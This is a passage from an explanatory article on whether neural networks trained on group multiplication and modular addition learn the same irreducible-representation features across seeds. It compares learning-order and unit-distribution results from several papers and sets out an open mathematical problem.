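Language models usually receive numbers in decimal notation, which is a structured input of this kind. Large pretrained models show Fourier features when they do arithmetic, and Marchetti and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) as one report of them. Decimal notation favours particular periods because the last digit of a number repeats every 10, so any function of that digit is a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Whether a number is even depends on period 2 alone, and its remainder on division by 5 depends on periods 5 and 5/2. A model that has to predict last digits may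 therefore tend to learn periods such as 2, 5 and 10 whatever its seed. If this explanation is right, a model trained on numbers written in base 12 should favour periods such as 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12.

### Dimension as a tie-breaker

For irreps of different dimensions, the ordering rule has a second ingredient. A dormant unit turns towards the remaining irrep with the highest value of

s^(k+1) / (Cd)^((k−1)/2).

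Here k is the number of elements to multiply and d is the irrep's dimension. The strength s is the most that the irrep's component of the code, which is a matrix, can stretch a vector. C is 1 if the irrep is equivalent to its complex conjugate and 2 otherwise. One-hot inputs give every irrep the same s, so only C and d remain. For S5, where C is always 1, the scores are:

| Irreps of S5 | Two elements | Five elements |
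|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 |
| Standard, and standard times sign | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Both five-dimensional irreps | 0.45 | 0.040 |
| Six-dimensional | 0.41 | 0.028 |

Marchetti and colleagues conclude that this establishes a form of strong universality, since networks should learn irreps in order of increasing dimension. They suggest that Chughtai and colleagues could not see the order clearly because it is subtle for two elements. The table partly supports this explanation. The sign's score is well ahead of the others, which are close together, and the sign did come first across the 50 seeds. But the rule predicts a tie between the standard irrep and its product with the sign, and the networks clearly preferred the standard one. The rule also doesn't fit the A5 network that learned a five-dimensional irrep before a three-dimensional one, though that network had ReLU units and ordinary starting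 weights.

In the direct test, which was small, Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on sequences of two to five elements drawn from the six symmetries of a triangle. The delay between learning the sign irrep and learning the two-dimensional irrep grew with sequence length. But they also used larger starting weights for longer sequences, and a lower learning rate for sequences of two elements than for longer ones. Both settings affect how long a network takes to learn, so the growing delay may not be due to sequence length alone.

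The result is also narrower than strong universality as Chughtai and colleagues defined it, because it concerns only the order of learning in one type of network with very small starting weights. Networks can still learn tied irreps in a different order from seed to seed, and a network too narrow to learn them all could end up with a different set depending on the seed.

### An even spread over commutative groups

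The paper on group composition by He and colleagues (June 2026) keeps one-hot inputs and reaches a common set of features in a different way. Its proof that each squaring unit almost surely settles on one irrep uses a quantity called the unit's energy. The energy is a sum over all irreps, and each term is a product of the unit's left, right and output weights in that irrep. Training increases the energy while the norm of each weight vector stays fixed.

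A case with two frequencies illustrates why one of them wins. Suppose that all phases are aligned and that each list of weights has strength s at one frequency and t at the other, with s² + t² = 1. The energy is then proportional to s³ + t³:

| s | t | s³ + t³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.728 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.888 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

An even mixture of two frequencies is an equilibrium, but any small advantage for one grows until the other is gone. The proof shows that, in general, every equilibrium other than a single irrep with aligned weights is either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights that has probability zero.

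For commutative groups, each unit is equally likely to learn any non-trivial irrep. In the limit of infinitely many units, equal shares of the units learn each of these irreps, with phases spread evenly around the circle, so all seeds produce the same network function.

We can estimate how quickly networks of ordinary width approach this limit for addition modulo 113 by assuming that each unit draws one of the 56 frequencies independently. The last column ignores the terms that depend on the units' phases.

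| Hidden units | Units per frequency, on average | Frequencies missing, on average | Correlation between two seeds' logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 0.70 |
| 512 | 9.1 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| 4,096 | 73 | 0 | 0.99 |

As width grows, networks trained from two different seeds thus come to use the same set of frequencies well before they match in how strongly they use each one. A pair with no frequency in common, like networks A and B, is practically impossible at these widths.

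Apart from a constant, the infinitely wide network gives the correct answer a score of 2, the double of each input a score of 1, and all other candidates a score of 0. For 5 + 4 modulo 13, the correct answer is 9, and the next-highest scores go to 10 and 8. These extra scores come from the squares of the single inputs, which do not cancel because both inputs share one table of weights in this part of the paper. The scores are the same for every seed, so wide networks should agree on their second-best answers as well as on the correct one.

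The even spread requires a commutative group in which only the trivial irrep equals its own complex conjugate, so the group must have an odd number of elements. Addition modulo 113 qualifies, but addition modulo 66 or 118 does not.

### What is unproved for other groups

For non-commutative groups, He and colleagues have not proved how the units divide among the irreps, or that the resulting network answers every pair correctly. They checked the accuracy by experiment, and a network trained on a non-commutative group of 21 elements reached 100 per cent.

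Their experiment on S4 suggests that the division is uneven. The share of units increased with the dimension of the irrep, although the upper limit on a unit's energy decreases with dimension. For an irrep of dimension d, that limit is a constant divided by √(Cd), which is the same dependence on dimension as in the ordering rule of Marchetti and colleagues for two elements. He and colleagues attribute the trend in shares to the starting weights. On average, a random list of weights for S4 has 9/24 of its squared length in each three-dimensional irrep and 1/24 in the sign irrep, so most units start closer to a three-dimensional irrep.

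The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because the first irrep a network learns can still end up with few units. Marchetti and colleagues predict which irrep the network learns first, and a few well-placed units are enough to learn it. The S4 experiment measures how many units end up learning each irrep.

Neither result explains why the six-dimensional irrep, which has the largest share of the starting weights for S5, was missing from all 50 networks. Those networks had ReLU units, a trainable embedding, weight decay and limited width, none of which He and colleagues' theorem covers. The theorem also assumes training on all pairs, and He and colleagues list the effect of a training split, including grokking, as an open problem.

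Even for squaring networks, there is another gap between the theorem and real training. The proof replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate while the logits are small. He and colleagues show that the true and approximate weights stay close for any fixed length of time if the output scale is small enough, but the units settle on a single irrep only as training time goes to infinity.

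### The probability of each irrep

The survey *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) poses the remaining uncertainty as an open problem for mathematicians. The setup is a fixed finite group and a network with one hidden layer of a given width, whose starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution. The network is trained by gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, on the usual loss plus weight decay. The irreps visible in the trained network's outputs form a random subset of the group's irreps. The problem is to find the probability distribution of this subset as a function of the width and the strength of weight decay. The survey names the tables of Chughtai and colleagues as the data that a solution would have to explain.

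Its motivation is that several algorithms can fit the same training data equally well but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Predicting that behaviour requires knowing which algorithm the network learned.

Parts of the answer are already known. For addition modulo a prime, the relabelling symmetry makes every frequency equally likely, but it leaves open how many are learned on average and which sets are more likely than others. For very wide squaring networks without weight decay, He and colleagues answer both questions when p is odd, because these networks learn all the frequencies. For S5, symmetry doesn't help, and a theorem would have to derive six separate probabilities and the correlations between them.

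A solution would also have to set a threshold for "visible in the outputs" and specify whether the network trains on every pair, because the statement does neither. With a low threshold, doubled frequencies counted as separate in the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained without attention. The published tables come from networks trained on a sample of the pairs, and half of those networks are transformers. A theorem about a network with one hidden layer trained on the full multiplication table could therefore be correct and still not match the tables.
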